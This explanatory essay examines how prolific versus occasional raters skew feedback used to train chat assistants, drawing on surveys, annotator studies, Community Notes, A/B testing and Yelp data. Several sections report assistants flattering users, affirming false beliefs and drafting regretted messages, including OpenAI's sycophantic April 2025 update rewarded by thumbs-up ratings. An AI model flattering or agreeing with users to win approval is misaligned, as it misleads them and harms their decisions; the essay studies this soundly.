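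Occasional raters most resemble occasional Wikipedia editors in what prompts them to act. Most readers never edit Wikipedia, and those who do so once have presumably found something they knew to be wrong or missing. Their corrections tend to last. A user whose first rating is a thumbs-down may have an equally specific reason, such as a wrong dose or a bus route that closed last year. Unlike a Wikipedia correction, though, a thumbs-down without a comment doesn't show the reason, so the company can't tell it from one left by someone who was merely in a hurry.

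## Whose judgments are missed when a few people supply most of them?

A company can reweight the ratings it has, but it can't recover the opinions of people who gave none. How much information it loses depends on how much those people differ from prolific raters. Researchers have measured many differences between heavy users of chat assistants and everyone else, but hardly any between prolific and occasional raters.

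### Who the heavy users are

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February. About half never used chatbots, and about a quarter used them every day. Men were more likely than women to be daily users (27% vs. 20%), although nearly equal shares used chatbots at all. A third of adults under 50 used them daily, while only 23% of people aged 65 and over used them at all. Roughly half of Asian Americans were daily users, compared with a quarter or fewer of White, Black and Hispanic Americans. Chatbot use was also more common among upper-income adults (66%) than lower-income adults (41%). Political party made almost no difference.

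Users aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of all ChatGPT messages, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a summary of a 2025 study. But OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) describes growth across age groups and countries, and a rising share of use by people with typically feminine names. OpenAI's figures leave out company and university accounts. In November 2025, 61% of men and 49% of women said they used AI in their jobs at least occasionally, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), which also found that use rises with education.

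Experienced and new users bring different tasks. In Anthropic's data on Claude, people who had signed up a year earlier devoted 38% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 44% for the newest users. The tasks whose users had held accounts longest, on average, included AI research, revising manuscripts and raising money for startups. Newer users were more likely to ask for haikus, sports scores and party food. These comparisons are based on account age, not frequency of use. There seem to be no comparable figures on which languages heavy users write in.

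Heavy users also like AI more. Everything PR News' *Does Daily AI Use Predict Views of AI?* (2026) describes a February poll of 1,228 likely voters by Data for Progress. Favourable views of AI outnumbered unfavourable ones by 57 percentage points among daily users, while unfavourable views led by 42 points among people who rarely or never used it. The poll can't show whether using AI makes people like it or the other way round.

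Frequent use doesn't always go with optimism about AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30 were the most likely to use chatbots and the most pessimistic about AI, with 48% expecting it to harm society over the next 20 years and 14% expecting it to help. In the Data for Progress poll, voters under 45 were more favourable than older ones, perhaps because the poll asked for a general opinion of AI rather than a forecast. Liking AI doesn't make someone a lenient rater either. Chatbot Arena's more experienced voters were slightly harsher than the rest.

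Much less is known about the people who rate. Anthropic's researchers collected 42,857 thumbs ratings of Claude in October 2024, and 76% were thumbs-up. *Who's in Charge?* warns that these raters are self-selected and may mostly rate answers that were notably good or bad. This is a sensible assumption, but the paper doesn't present it as a measured result.

Heavy users have more chances to rate, so prolific raters probably resemble them somewhat, though many heavy users may never rate. Long-term crowdworkers differed in age and sex from their workforce as a whole.

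### Models that learn their annotators

If a few people supply most of the data, a model may learn their habits along with the task. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested this in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, using three language datasets that crowdworkers had written. Two contained multiple-choice questions. For the third, MNLI, workers read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither.

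The researchers trained BERT, a language model then near the state of the art, on each collection. They first gave it only the exercises, then added a code identifying the writer.

| Collection | Writers | Written by the top five | Accuracy without code | Accuracy with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 53% | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 70% | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MNLI | 380 | 22% | 82.9% | 84.5% |

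Knowing who wrote a science question should help answer it only if writers have habits that give the answer away. Suppose one worker tends to make the correct option the longest. A model trained on hundreds of this worker's questions can score well on the worker's other questions by choosing the longest option, but will do badly on questions by someone who doesn't share the habit. The gain from knowing the writer was small enough on CommonsenseQA to be chance, but the gains on the other two datasets were unlikely to be.

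BERT could often identify prolific writers without the code. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most productive writers of CommonsenseQA, and 0.8 for the top writer of OpenBookQA, who wrote 24% of the questions. It scored below 0.5 for the top MNLI writers.

Geva and colleagues then removed five occasional writers from the training data, tested the model on those writers' questions, and compared the result with that from a random sample of the same size. They did this for five groups of writers. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for all five groups, though the size of each drop is uncertain because the smallest groups had written only about 50 questions. On the other two collections, accuracy fell for some groups and rose for others.

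The occasional writers' questions may have been harder. The researchers checked this explanation for the prolific writers by moving 10–30% of one writer's questions into the training data and testing the model on the rest. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on both multiple-choice collections, which shouldn't happen if the questions were just difficult. It barely changed on MNLI, which was far larger and depended less on a few people. The researchers did not run this check for the occasional writers, so difficulty could still explain part of the 12-to-23-point drops.

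These workers wrote the material, while chatbot users judge answers that a model wrote, but people who only judge also have habits that a model can learn. *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* (Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues, 2024) used seven collections in which people labelled texts, for example as hate speech or as angry. Giving the model each judge's identity improved its predictions of individual labels in all seven, by between 0.4 and 9 points on a 100-point scale. The number of labels each person had given mattered more than the number of people or texts. A model can therefore learn the quirks of a prolific judge quite well, but has little data on an occasional one.

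Chat ratings fall somewhere between the two cases, because the person rating the answer also wrote the request. A programmer who gives hundreds of thumbs-up to terse answers probably also phrases questions in a recognisable way. A reward model might learn to prefer terse answers only for questions phrased that way, which would limit the effect on other users. But a beginner who copied the same phrasing from a forum would still get a terse answer.

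Later tests on human preferences for chatbot answers are suggestive. PRISM is a public collection of preferences from about 1,500 people. *PEBS* (2026) describes a reward model trained on most of these people and tested on 278 others. It correctly predicted which of two answers the new people preferred in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure alone can't show whether the model made errors because the raters were unfamiliar, since some preferences are hard to predict even for familiar raters. *LoRe* (2025) compares several methods of adapting a reward model to individuals. One did well on people it had trained on but significantly worse on new people. The paper's own method improved with more examples from each new person, which doesn't help with someone who rates only once.

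Neither test shows what happens when a few raters supply most of the judgments, because nobody in PRISM contributed more than 50. But *Drift* (2025) shows that PRISM records how often each person uses language models. A researcher could train one reward model on daily users' judgments and another on an equal number from everyone else, then test both on people who seldom use assistants.

### The small core on Community Notes

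On X, a few raters can affect how the system interprets everybody's ratings. Community Notes publishes a note only when people who usually disagree both find it helpful. To work out who usually disagrees, it fits a model to the ratings, which *Two Fault Lines* reconstructs. In words, the basic formula is:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

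Each rater's and each note's viewpoint is a number on a scale centered on zero. If a rater and a note are on the same side of zero, the product of their numbers is positive and the model's predicted rating is higher. A note that raters on both sides approve of gets a high helpfulness score, which the publication rule uses.

The top 1% of raters supplied nearly a quarter of the ratings, which works out to about 10,700 people averaging about 4,600 ratings each. Every rating counts equally when the system fits the model, so an average member of this group has as much influence as 460 people with ten ratings each. The main disagreement among these prolific raters can become the scale on which the system places everyone else. If they disagree mainly about party politics, the system may miss a disagreement that matters more to other raters, such as whether to trust health agencies.

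*Two Fault Lines* finds a second kind of disagreement that a single scale leaves out, and interprets it as trust in institutions. It says the busiest raters' views may be unrepresentative, but does not show that those raters are responsible for this disagreement. A good test would be to refit the model without them, much as Chen and colleagues removed the top 1% of Chatbot Arena voters.

The paper's other warning is about noise from people with few ratings. The model pulls its estimate of each person's viewpoint towards zero unless there is strong evidence for a different value, which keeps a handful of ratings from having too much influence. An occasional rater with strong opinions therefore looks like a moderate, and their approval of a note from the other side counts as weaker evidence of agreement across the divide than it really is.

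The data fit this account. The model shows a single cluster around the middle of the left–right scale among all raters, but two camps among those with at least 50 ratings. Some of that difference could be real, since people with strong political views may rate more. The analysis also excludes anyone with fewer than ten ratings, so it can't describe people who rate once.

Some groups hardly appear. Only 1,921 of 2.3 million notes were in Greek script, and they received a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 overall. X published 7.8% of the Greek notes and 10.9% of all notes. Adjusting for the number of ratings raised the Greek figure to 11.7%, so the main problem was a shortage of raters. A company could face the same problem with an assistant's answers in Greek. It could give the few Greek ratings more weight, but the results would depend heavily on the tastes of a few Greek speakers.

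### A difference in tone

News comments are an example of how much a busy minority can differ from the majority. *Disproportionate Voices* (Kim and Noh, 2025) analysed 260 million comments by 6.2 million people on Naver News, South Korea's largest news site, from 2008 to 2020. The most active 10% of commenters wrote about half of the comments.

The researchers trained a model to sort comments into civil, uncivil (rude or insulting) and hateful (directed at a social group), and applied it to 1% of the comments from each of three groups of commenters. Among the least active 40% of commenters, 61% of comments were civil and 6% were hateful. For the most active 1%, the figures were 40% and 15%. The next most active 9% fell in between, at 44% and 12%.

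Frequent commenters were especially dominant in politics, where people may be ruder however often they comment. But the gap also appeared within other subjects, so subject alone can't explain it. Kim and Noh can't tell whether angry people comment more or commenting makes people angrier. Their model also makes mistakes, although four alternative models showed the same pattern.

A random sample of these comments would make the Korean public seem much more hostile than most commenters are, and it would leave out people who only read the news. Thumbs ratings don't necessarily have the same slant, because only the company sees them, whereas commenters can provoke other readers. Three-quarters of the Claude ratings were positive.

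### Short tests miss light users

Companies usually test a change by giving it to a random half of the users who visit during the test. Wang, Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, point out in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (2019) that frequent users are more likely to be included. Suppose a website has 200 users, half of whom visit every day while the other half have a 50% chance of visiting on any day. A one-day test will include all 100 heavy users but only about 50 light ones, so heavy users will make up about two-thirds of the sample.

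A longer test includes more of the light users. Someone who visits on any given day with probability *p* has a 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> chance of appearing at least once in *k* days. After a week, nearly all the light users in the example will have appeared, but someone who visits about once a month has only a 38% chance of appearing in a two-week test. Wang and colleagues prove that when a site has many such people, the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*k*, so doubling the length of a test only halves the bias.

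If the bias is proportional to 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of days of data, it can be corrected. Suppose the estimated benefit of a change is 11.00 with seven days of data and 11.17 with six. The true benefit is then 7 × 11.00 − 6 × 11.17, or about 10. In practice, the researchers leave out each day in turn and average the results. In a simulated 14-day test with a true benefit of 0.333, the ordinary estimate was 0.022 too high and the corrected one was 0.002 too low. When the researchers added a novelty effect that wore off with use, the correction removed only about two-thirds of the error.

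The method assumes that the change doesn't affect how often people visit. That is doubtful for a chat assistant, since a bad version might stop light users from coming back. Heavy users are also more likely to be in the test and, once there, have more answers to rate. The correction doesn't address this second bias.

### The average user, the average conversation and the people outside

Developers could reply that frequent users should count for more because they account for so much of the use. If one person has fifty conversations a week and another has two, a change that helps the first will improve many more conversations than a change that helps the second.

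In the website example, the one-day sample over-represents heavy users only if the aim is to describe the average user. Heavy users make 100 visits a day and light users make 50, so a sample that is two-thirds heavy users represents visits in exact proportion.

The two aims can lead to opposite decisions. In a hypothetical example, an assistant has 100 heavy users, who each have 50 conversations a week, and 900 light users, who each have two. The company is considering shorter answers, which 80% of heavy users and 30% of light users would prefer. Heavy users rate one conversation in 50, and light users rate one in 100.

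| What the company counts | From heavy users | From light users | In favour of shorter answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 | 900 | 35% |
| Conversations per week | 5,000 | 1,800 | 67% |
| Ratings per week | 100 | 18 | 72% |

Most users would dislike the change, but it would improve most conversations for the user. The raw ratings overstate support by either standard, because heavy users in this example are also more inclined to rate their conversations. So the argument about use justifies giving more weight to heavy users, but not to prolific raters. A company that wants to represent the average conversation should weight people by how much they use the assistant, which it already knows.

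Counting conversations equally also has problems. Fifty routine questions about spreadsheets may matter less than one about whether chest pain is an emergency. People may also use an assistant rarely because it suits them badly. Suppose the company shortens the answers and every light user cuts back from two conversations a week to one. Approval per conversation rises from 67% to 72%, although nobody is happier. If the light users leave altogether, approval reaches 80%.

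The average user is a better target for an assistant that should serve all its users equally, such as one a city provides to answer questions about housing benefits. Each person's ratings should then count about the same in total, however many they gave. This gives more weight to people who gave only one or two ratings, which makes the results noisier.

Neither target includes people who don't use the assistant. In the Pew survey, 60% of non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason. According to Search Engine Journal's report on the same survey, 54% cited worries about personal information and 45% cited distrust of chatbots' accuracy. Better answers might win over some of those who distrust chatbots' accuracy but would do little about privacy. Only 21% of non-users, or about a tenth of all adults, thought they were at least somewhat likely to use a chatbot in the next year.

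A company that wants to attract people who don't use its assistant has to recruit them, give them the assistant and ask what they think. Its newest users are a poor substitute, because they have already decided that the assistant is worth trying. The company should also let the recruits ask their own questions. A 70-year-old who has never wanted a chatbot can say whether an answer about Python is polite, but that won't show what would make the assistant useful to them.

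## Do reliance and attachment distort heavy users' ratings?

Heavy users may also rate differently because of their relationship with the assistant. Suppose Tomas talks to an assistant every evening after his divorce. He comes to depend on it and grows fond of how it takes his side. When it tells him that his ex-wife is a narcissist, he feels understood and gives a thumbs-up. If enough people do the same and the company trains on their ratings, the assistant will take users' side more often, including when they are wrong.

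This explanation holds only if heavy users tend to be more attached than other people, attachment makes them rate more generously, and the behaviour they reward is bad for them. Researchers have some evidence on each point, but hardly any covering all three in the same people.

Reliance without attachment may even make users rate more strictly. A translator who can't meet her deadlines without a chat assistant may feel no attachment to it, and she has good reason to mark down mistakes that cost her money.

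### Emotional use of ChatGPT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, compared heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode with randomly chosen voice users. Heavy users were those who ranked in the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day. In a voluntary survey answered by 1,743 heavy users and 2,333 others, heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and slightly more distressed by changes to its voice or personality. Only a minority of either group considered it a friend.

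Software searched the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users for signs of emotional use, such as affection or requests for support. Most users showed any given sign rarely or never, but a small number showed it in more than half of their conversations. A company that discounted all heavy users' ratings because of attachment would therefore mostly discount ratings from people who show little sign of it.

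*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 28-day trial by the same team. The 981 people who finished it used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged nearly 28 minutes. After adjustment for their earlier scores, people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable at the end. Phang and colleagues found significant increases in dependence among the heaviest users.

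The researchers did not assign how long people used ChatGPT, so these are only correlations. The correlation between total time and the change in how much people socialised was −0.22. People who socialised less at the start also later used ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), so isolation may lead to heavy use as well as follow from it.

The researchers did randomly assign the type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended) and whether people typed to ChatGPT, spoke to a neutral voice or spoke to a more expressive, "engaging" one. People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those who typed. Yet after adjustment for time spent, they were less dependent than those who typed, which is not what one would expect if an engaging voice created attachment. The adjustment makes this result harder to interpret, though, because the voice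 affected how long people used ChatGPT. People who spent equal time with different versions may therefore have differed to begin with.

Neither paper compares how heavy and light users rated the same answers. Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted the chatbot more were more dependent on it, but trusting an assistant in general is different from rating its answers highly.

### Thumbs-up for conversations that may do harm

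*Who's in Charge?*, the study of Claude conversations, provides better evidence that people reward behaviour that may harm them. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. An assistant might contribute by agreeing that a user's neighbours are spying on them, calling their partner toxic, or writing a break-up message that the user sends unchanged.

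A transcript seldom reveals what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A Claude model graded this potential in each conversation from "none" to "severe". Severe ratings were rare, and the most common kind, for potential to distort beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 of the 1.5 million conversations they examined from December 2025.

To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. About 80% of the ratings were thumbs-up. The share was above average when users had adopted false beliefs, and when a conversation had moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions. It was well below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values. Those users often expressed regret, for instance about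 sending a message that Claude had drafted. Users evidently give lower ratings for harm they notice, which doesn't include beliefs they don't know are false.

The researchers point out limits to this comparison. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious reply. Users also choose whether to rate, and the mix of people who do may have changed. In the year to October 2025, the share of thumbs-up ratings rose by eight points, and the potential for disempowerment became more common in rated conversations. One possible reason is that as models improved, people had fewer simple failures to complain about, so personal conversations made up a larger share of the total.

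The study does not separate frequent from occasional raters, because the researchers examined conversations one at a time and did not follow users. They found more potential for disempowerment in conversations with signs of attachment and dependence. But they compared ratings for the three kinds of distortion, not for attachment itself. Attached users may therefore have more of the conversations that earn high ratings without rating more generously.

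Training on human preferences doesn't always make the problem worse. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated up to 32 replies to each, and picked the one that a standard reward model scored highest. Picking these replies barely changed the share that were disempowering. But that reward model was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and one trained only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might behave differently.

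### The flattering update

OpenAI believes the thumbs reward and the other changes in its April 2025 ChatGPT update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users liked the new version in a small trial that measured thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and how much people used it.

OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone who is told that their plan to quit their job is brilliant may give the response a thumbs-up that evening and regret the decision months later, after the company has already counted the rating.

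The expert testers who found the model slightly off design how models behave and spend a lot of time with each new version. Their warning is weak evidence that experience protects people from flattery, because it was vague. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to test for flattery. They also had advantages that most heavy users lack. They knew OpenAI's written standard for good behaviour, which discourages flattery, and it was their job to look for faults, whereas Tomas, who has spent as many hours with an assistant as some of them, is looking for comfort.

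OpenAI said afterwards that it would give more weight to such testers and might let volunteers try some new models before release. Volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts, and many may already be prolific raters. They would give more detailed feedback, but they would catch the next flattering model only if they were less swayed by flattery than the users in the April trial.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

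OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model behind that update, from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after a backlash, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

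OpenAI retired the model again on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people. The percentage may also understate the model's appeal if OpenAI counted people without a subscription, who couldn't choose it.

Not everyone who objected was emotionally attached. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign and found signs of attachment, such as treating the model as a companion, in 27% of them. About 6% expressed both attachment and practical dependence. Some people complained that OpenAI had disrupted their work without warning, and others that it had taken away their right to choose. In a larger collection of about 57,000 posts, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found that 30%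 were about experiences with GPT-4o or OpenAI's handling of the controversy, and about 10% about users' rights and the governance of AI. Both analyses count posts rather than people, so a few people could have written many of them.

OpenAI says the feedback from subscribers directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A small group's preferences therefore influenced an assistant that hundreds of millions of people use, although OpenAI also added settings that let each user adjust its warmth.

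The campaign suggests that attachment can lower ratings as well as raise them. A user who misses GPT-4o may give its replacement a thumbs-down just because it is different. If a company tests a less flattering version on such users, their ratings will reflect that they miss the old one, and the company won't learn from them whether the new one gives worse advice.

### What weeks of use reveal

Long use can also make people more critical, because some faults don't show in a single session. Suppose an assistant calls a user's plan to open a bakery inspired, and a week later praises the plan to close it just as warmly. Either reply alone might be encouraging, but someone who saw both would have reason to discount the praise. Only a returning user can discover that an assistant has forgotten an allergy mentioned last week, or that it consoles people with the same three sentences every time. More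 experienced voters on Chatbot Arena were slightly harsher.

The best test of this is a trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The researchers altered an open-weight model's internal workings to make versions that were more or less "relationship-seeking". The friendlier versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user, while the others were cool and formal. About 2,000 British adults each talked to one version for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated it after each conversation.

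In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points, because people had tired of the friendly versions and come to like the cool ones more. Both kinds scored about the same on helpfulness, and this hardly changed over the month. Friendliness therefore influenced first ratings more than later ones, which counts against relying on occasional raters, at least for judging whether an assistant is pleasant rather than useful.

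People grew more attached even as the friendly versions lost their appeal. Each week, participants reported feeling sadder when their conversations ended, especially if they used a friendly version. Across all versions, 23% of participants came to like the model less but felt sadder about parting from it.

Individual results give the original concern some support, however. Over the month, about 68% of participants became sadder about parting from the model, and two-thirds of them also came to like it more, compared with 43% of everyone else. So attachment and ratings tended to rise together, although people may have become attached because they liked the model, not the other way round. The trial also kept people talking to a version they had not chosen. Outside a trial, people who tire of a friendly assistant can leave, so the heavy users who remain may be fonder of it than these participants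 were.

The appeal of flattery seems to fade less easily than that of friendliness. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), Americans discussed personal dilemmas with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot in 12 sessions over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. People with the flattering chatbot consistently found their conversations more helpful than the other groups did, and felt increasingly understood. By the end, they were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7).

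The two trials may differ because people tire of jokes and shows of affection, while agreement about a new problem still feels fresh. Participants in the flattery trial picked from 16 topics, so they may have had little chance to notice the chatbot praising opposite plans.

There is little direct evidence on whether heavy users are more susceptible to flattery. In a separate experiment with 391 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that how often people used AI made no significant difference to their ratings of a chatbot's support. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that flattery made people more willing to use a model again, and that this effect did not differ significantly with how much they used AI. These results give no sign that frequent users are easier or harder to flatter. But an experiment large enough to show that flattery works can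 still be too small to show that it works better on some people, and frequent use is not the same as attachment.

No published study seems to have measured users' attachment and then compared heavy and light users' ratings of the same answers. A company could make this comparison by asking both groups to choose between a flattering and a candid answer, sometimes to their own question and sometimes to a stranger's. If heavy users favoured flattery only in answers to their own questions, the company could still use their experience by having them judge other people's conversations.

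## When do a few prolific raters tell more than many occasional ones?

Attachment, rising standards and unusual tastes matter to a company only if they shift its average ratings away from what users in general think. Prolific raters may also be more careful, which is a reason to trust them more. A short formula shows how these effects trade off and how many occasional raters it takes to match a group of prolific ones.

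### Three kinds of error

Suppose users rate answers from one to five stars, and a company wants to know the average rating that all its users would give. (Whether that should mean the average person or the average conversation is a separate choice.) Each rating is the sum of four parts:

rating = true average + group bias + personal offset + noise

The group bias, *b*, is the gap between the group's average rating and the average for all users. The personal offset is the gap between one person's usual rating and the group's average. Some people are generous and others strict, so the offsets are spread around zero. Their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is τ². Noise has a variance of σ² and here includes luck in which answers the person got.

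If *m* people give *n* ratings each and the company averages them all, then:

expected squared error = *b*² + τ²/*m* + σ²/(*mn*)

Collecting more ratings from the same people reduces only the random error in individual ratings. A strict person is as strict on the five-hundredth rating as on the first, so personal offsets average out only when more people join. Adding people does not change the group bias.

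The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has published real ones for a chat assistant. Fifty prolific raters give 200 ratings each and, as a group, are biased by 0.10 stars. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 0.2 stars for their personal offsets and 0.3 stars for their noise. Occasional raters give two ratings each and have no group bias. Their personal offsets vary just as much, but they are less careful, so their noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 stars.

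| Part of the squared error | 50 prolific raters | 16 occasional raters |
|---|---|---|
| Group bias | 0.010000 | 0 |
| Personal offsets | 0.000800 | 0.002500 |
| Noise | 0.000009 | 0.007813 |
| Total | 0.010809 | 0.010313 |

The total error for *m* occasional raters is 0.165/*m*, so sixteen of them, with 32 ratings in all, do better than the fifty prolific raters with 10,000. Nearly all of the prolific group's error is bias, so another 200 ratings from each of them would hardly help. Even a million prolific raters of this kind would have an error of about 0.01, which is still larger than the error for 17 occasional raters.

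If the prolific group has no bias, its error falls to 0.000809. Doing better takes 204 occasional raters, which is many more people but only 408 ratings. Under these assumptions, 200 ratings from one prolific rater are about as informative as single ratings from three different prolific raters.

Prolific raters are therefore most useful when occasional ones are scarce, as they might be for answers in Greek or for a feature few people have tried. The next table shows how much bias the fifty prolific raters could have and still give the better estimate.

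| Occasional raters available | Their squared error | Prolific raters do better if their bias is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0165 | 0.125 stars |
| 20 | 0.0083 | 0.086 stars |
| 50 | 0.0033 | 0.050 stars |
| 100 | 0.0017 | 0.029 stars |
| 204 or more | 0.0008 or less | never |

A company can combine ratings from both groups, but a plain average of them all can be less accurate than the occasional raters' average alone. With the original bias of 0.10 stars, 100 occasional raters alone have an error of 0.00165. Adding the prolific group's 10,000 ratings and taking a plain average raises the error to 0.0104, about six times as much. Giving the prolific group's average a weight of 13% instead would reduce the error to 0.00143, but the company would need to know roughly how biased the group is to choose that weight.

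### When the example breaks down

The formula assumes that people make their errors independently, but occasional users may all be annoyed by the same outage or have read the same news story about the assistant. If the errors of any two occasional raters have a correlation of 0.05, and the prolific group is unchanged, it takes 62 occasional raters instead of 16 to do better than the prolific group. With a correlation of 0.1, no number is enough, because the shared error, like a bias, doesn't shrink as raters are added.

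Occasional raters may also be biased, since someone who rates once may do so because something went badly wrong. If this makes the occasional group's average 0.05 stars too low, it takes 20 occasional raters to do better than the prolific group. If the two groups are equally biased, it takes 204. If the occasional group's bias exceeds about 0.104 stars, the prolific group does better however many occasional raters there are. The advantage of occasional raters in the example therefore comes from the assumption that they are typical of all users, which a company would have to check.

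The result changes most when the company wants to compare two versions of its assistant. Suppose each prolific rater gives 100 ratings to each version, and each occasional rater gives one to each. If prolific raters are 0.10 stars too harsh on both versions, subtracting one average from the other removes that bias. It also removes personal offsets, since the same people rated both versions. Only noise is left, and the prolific raters have so much less of it that the company would need 13,889 occasional raters to do better.

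The bias cancels only if it is the same for both versions. On Chatbot Arena, voters became harsher towards pairs of unchanged models without changing their minds about which was stronger, which is some reason to expect general harshness to cancel. But differences in taste may not cancel. If one version gives shorter answers and prolific raters like brevity more than other users do, they will overrate that version. If this adds 0.10 stars to the gap between the versions, just 50 occasional raters would give a better estimate of the gap.

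### Elite reviewers on Yelp

The closest estimate of these quantities from real ratings is for restaurants. In *Aggregation of Consumer Ratings*, Dai, Jin and colleagues (2012) studied 134,730 Yelp reviews of 4,101 Seattle restaurants, written between 2004 and 2010. They compared ordinary reviewers with "elite" ones, who have a badge from Yelp for writing many high-quality reviews. The elite made up about a tenth of the reviewers and wrote about a third of the reviews.

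Nobody knows a restaurant's true quality, so the researchers inferred the noise from how reviews of the same restaurant differ. If two reviews appear a day apart, the restaurant has probably not changed, and most of the difference between them is noise. If they appear three years apart, the restaurant may also have changed, for example by hiring a new chef. The researchers assumed that quality changes a little every quarter and that earlier reviews can influence later reviewers.

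In the version of the model with quarterly drift, noise had a standard deviation of 0.93 stars for elite reviewers and 0.985 for the others. Elite reviewers were harsher by 0.006 stars, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Dai and colleagues weight each review by its precision, one divided by the variance of its noise. On these figures, an elite review gets about 12% more weight than an ordinary one written at the same time. Newer reviews also get more weight, because the restaurant may have changed, so an ordinary review outweighs an elite one if it is about 15 months newer. Dai and colleagues expected little improvement from weighting reviewers by their noise. Most of the difference between their adjusted ratings and Yelp's simple averages came from changes over time.

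The model provides little evidence that elite reviewers look precise because they copy the existing consensus. They gave earlier ratings a small positive weight, which was indistinguishable from zero in the fullest version of the model. Ordinary reviewers, by contrast, exaggerated their differences from earlier reviews, perhaps because they wanted to correct the average or because they wrote only when a meal surprised them.

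The study is weaker evidence about volume than about the elite badge, because half of the elite reviewers had written no more than six reviews of Seattle restaurants, and the most prolific reviewer in the data, with 453, was not elite. Among ordinary reviewers, those with more reviews were stricter, by about 0.06 stars per hundred reviews. Dai and colleagues also had no data on people who ate at a restaurant and didn't review it, so the lack of a gap between elite and ordinary reviewers doesn't show that either group is typical of diners.

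The Yelp noise estimate combines personal offsets with random error, because each person can post only one review per restaurant. In the example with fifty prolific raters, a single rating from an occasional rater had 2.2 times the combined variance of one from a prolific rater, compared with 1.12 times on Yelp. If chat assistants resemble Yelp, prolific raters are only slightly more reliable per rating, and even a small bias could cancel that advantage.

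### Estimating reliability from overlapping judgments

Badges and counts are only stand-ins for reliability. When several people judge the same items, a company can estimate each person's reliability without an answer key, using a method that the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979.

The computer starts with a guess at the correct label for each item, such as the majority vote. It then compares each person's labels with those guesses and makes a table of that person's habits, such as how often they call a sound answer bad. Next, it uses the tables to estimate how likely each possible label is for each item, giving more weight to people who seem reliable. It then updates the tables using these probabilities, and repeats the two steps until the results barely change.

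Suppose Ana correctly labels 90% of sound answers and 90% of faulty ones, while Ben and Carla each correctly label 60% of each. Half of all answers are sound. Ana calls an answer sound, and the other two call it faulty. If the answer is sound, the chance of these three labels is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144. If it is faulty, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036. The answer is therefore 80% likely to be sound, even though most of the raters called it faulty.

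The tables also correct for harshness. If Dev calls every faulty answer bad, but also 30% of the sound ones, an answer he calls good is certainly sound, while one he calls bad still has a 23% chance of being sound. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a guide to labelling with AI models, recommends the method when several annotators who may have different biases label the same items. It also describes an extension called GLAD, which estimates each item's difficulty as well as each annotator's ability.

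A rater who happens to get the hardest items will look unreliable. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies the Dawid–Skene approach to choices between chatbot answers and reduces each rater's table of error rates to one reliability score. It argues that the method will not unfairly penalize raters who judge many ambiguous pairs, because it estimates the true preferences at the same time. That protection seems incomplete. If raters must pick a winner and every pair someone judges is a toss-up, the method cannot distinguish that person's careful choices from guesses, and the score will be about 50%.

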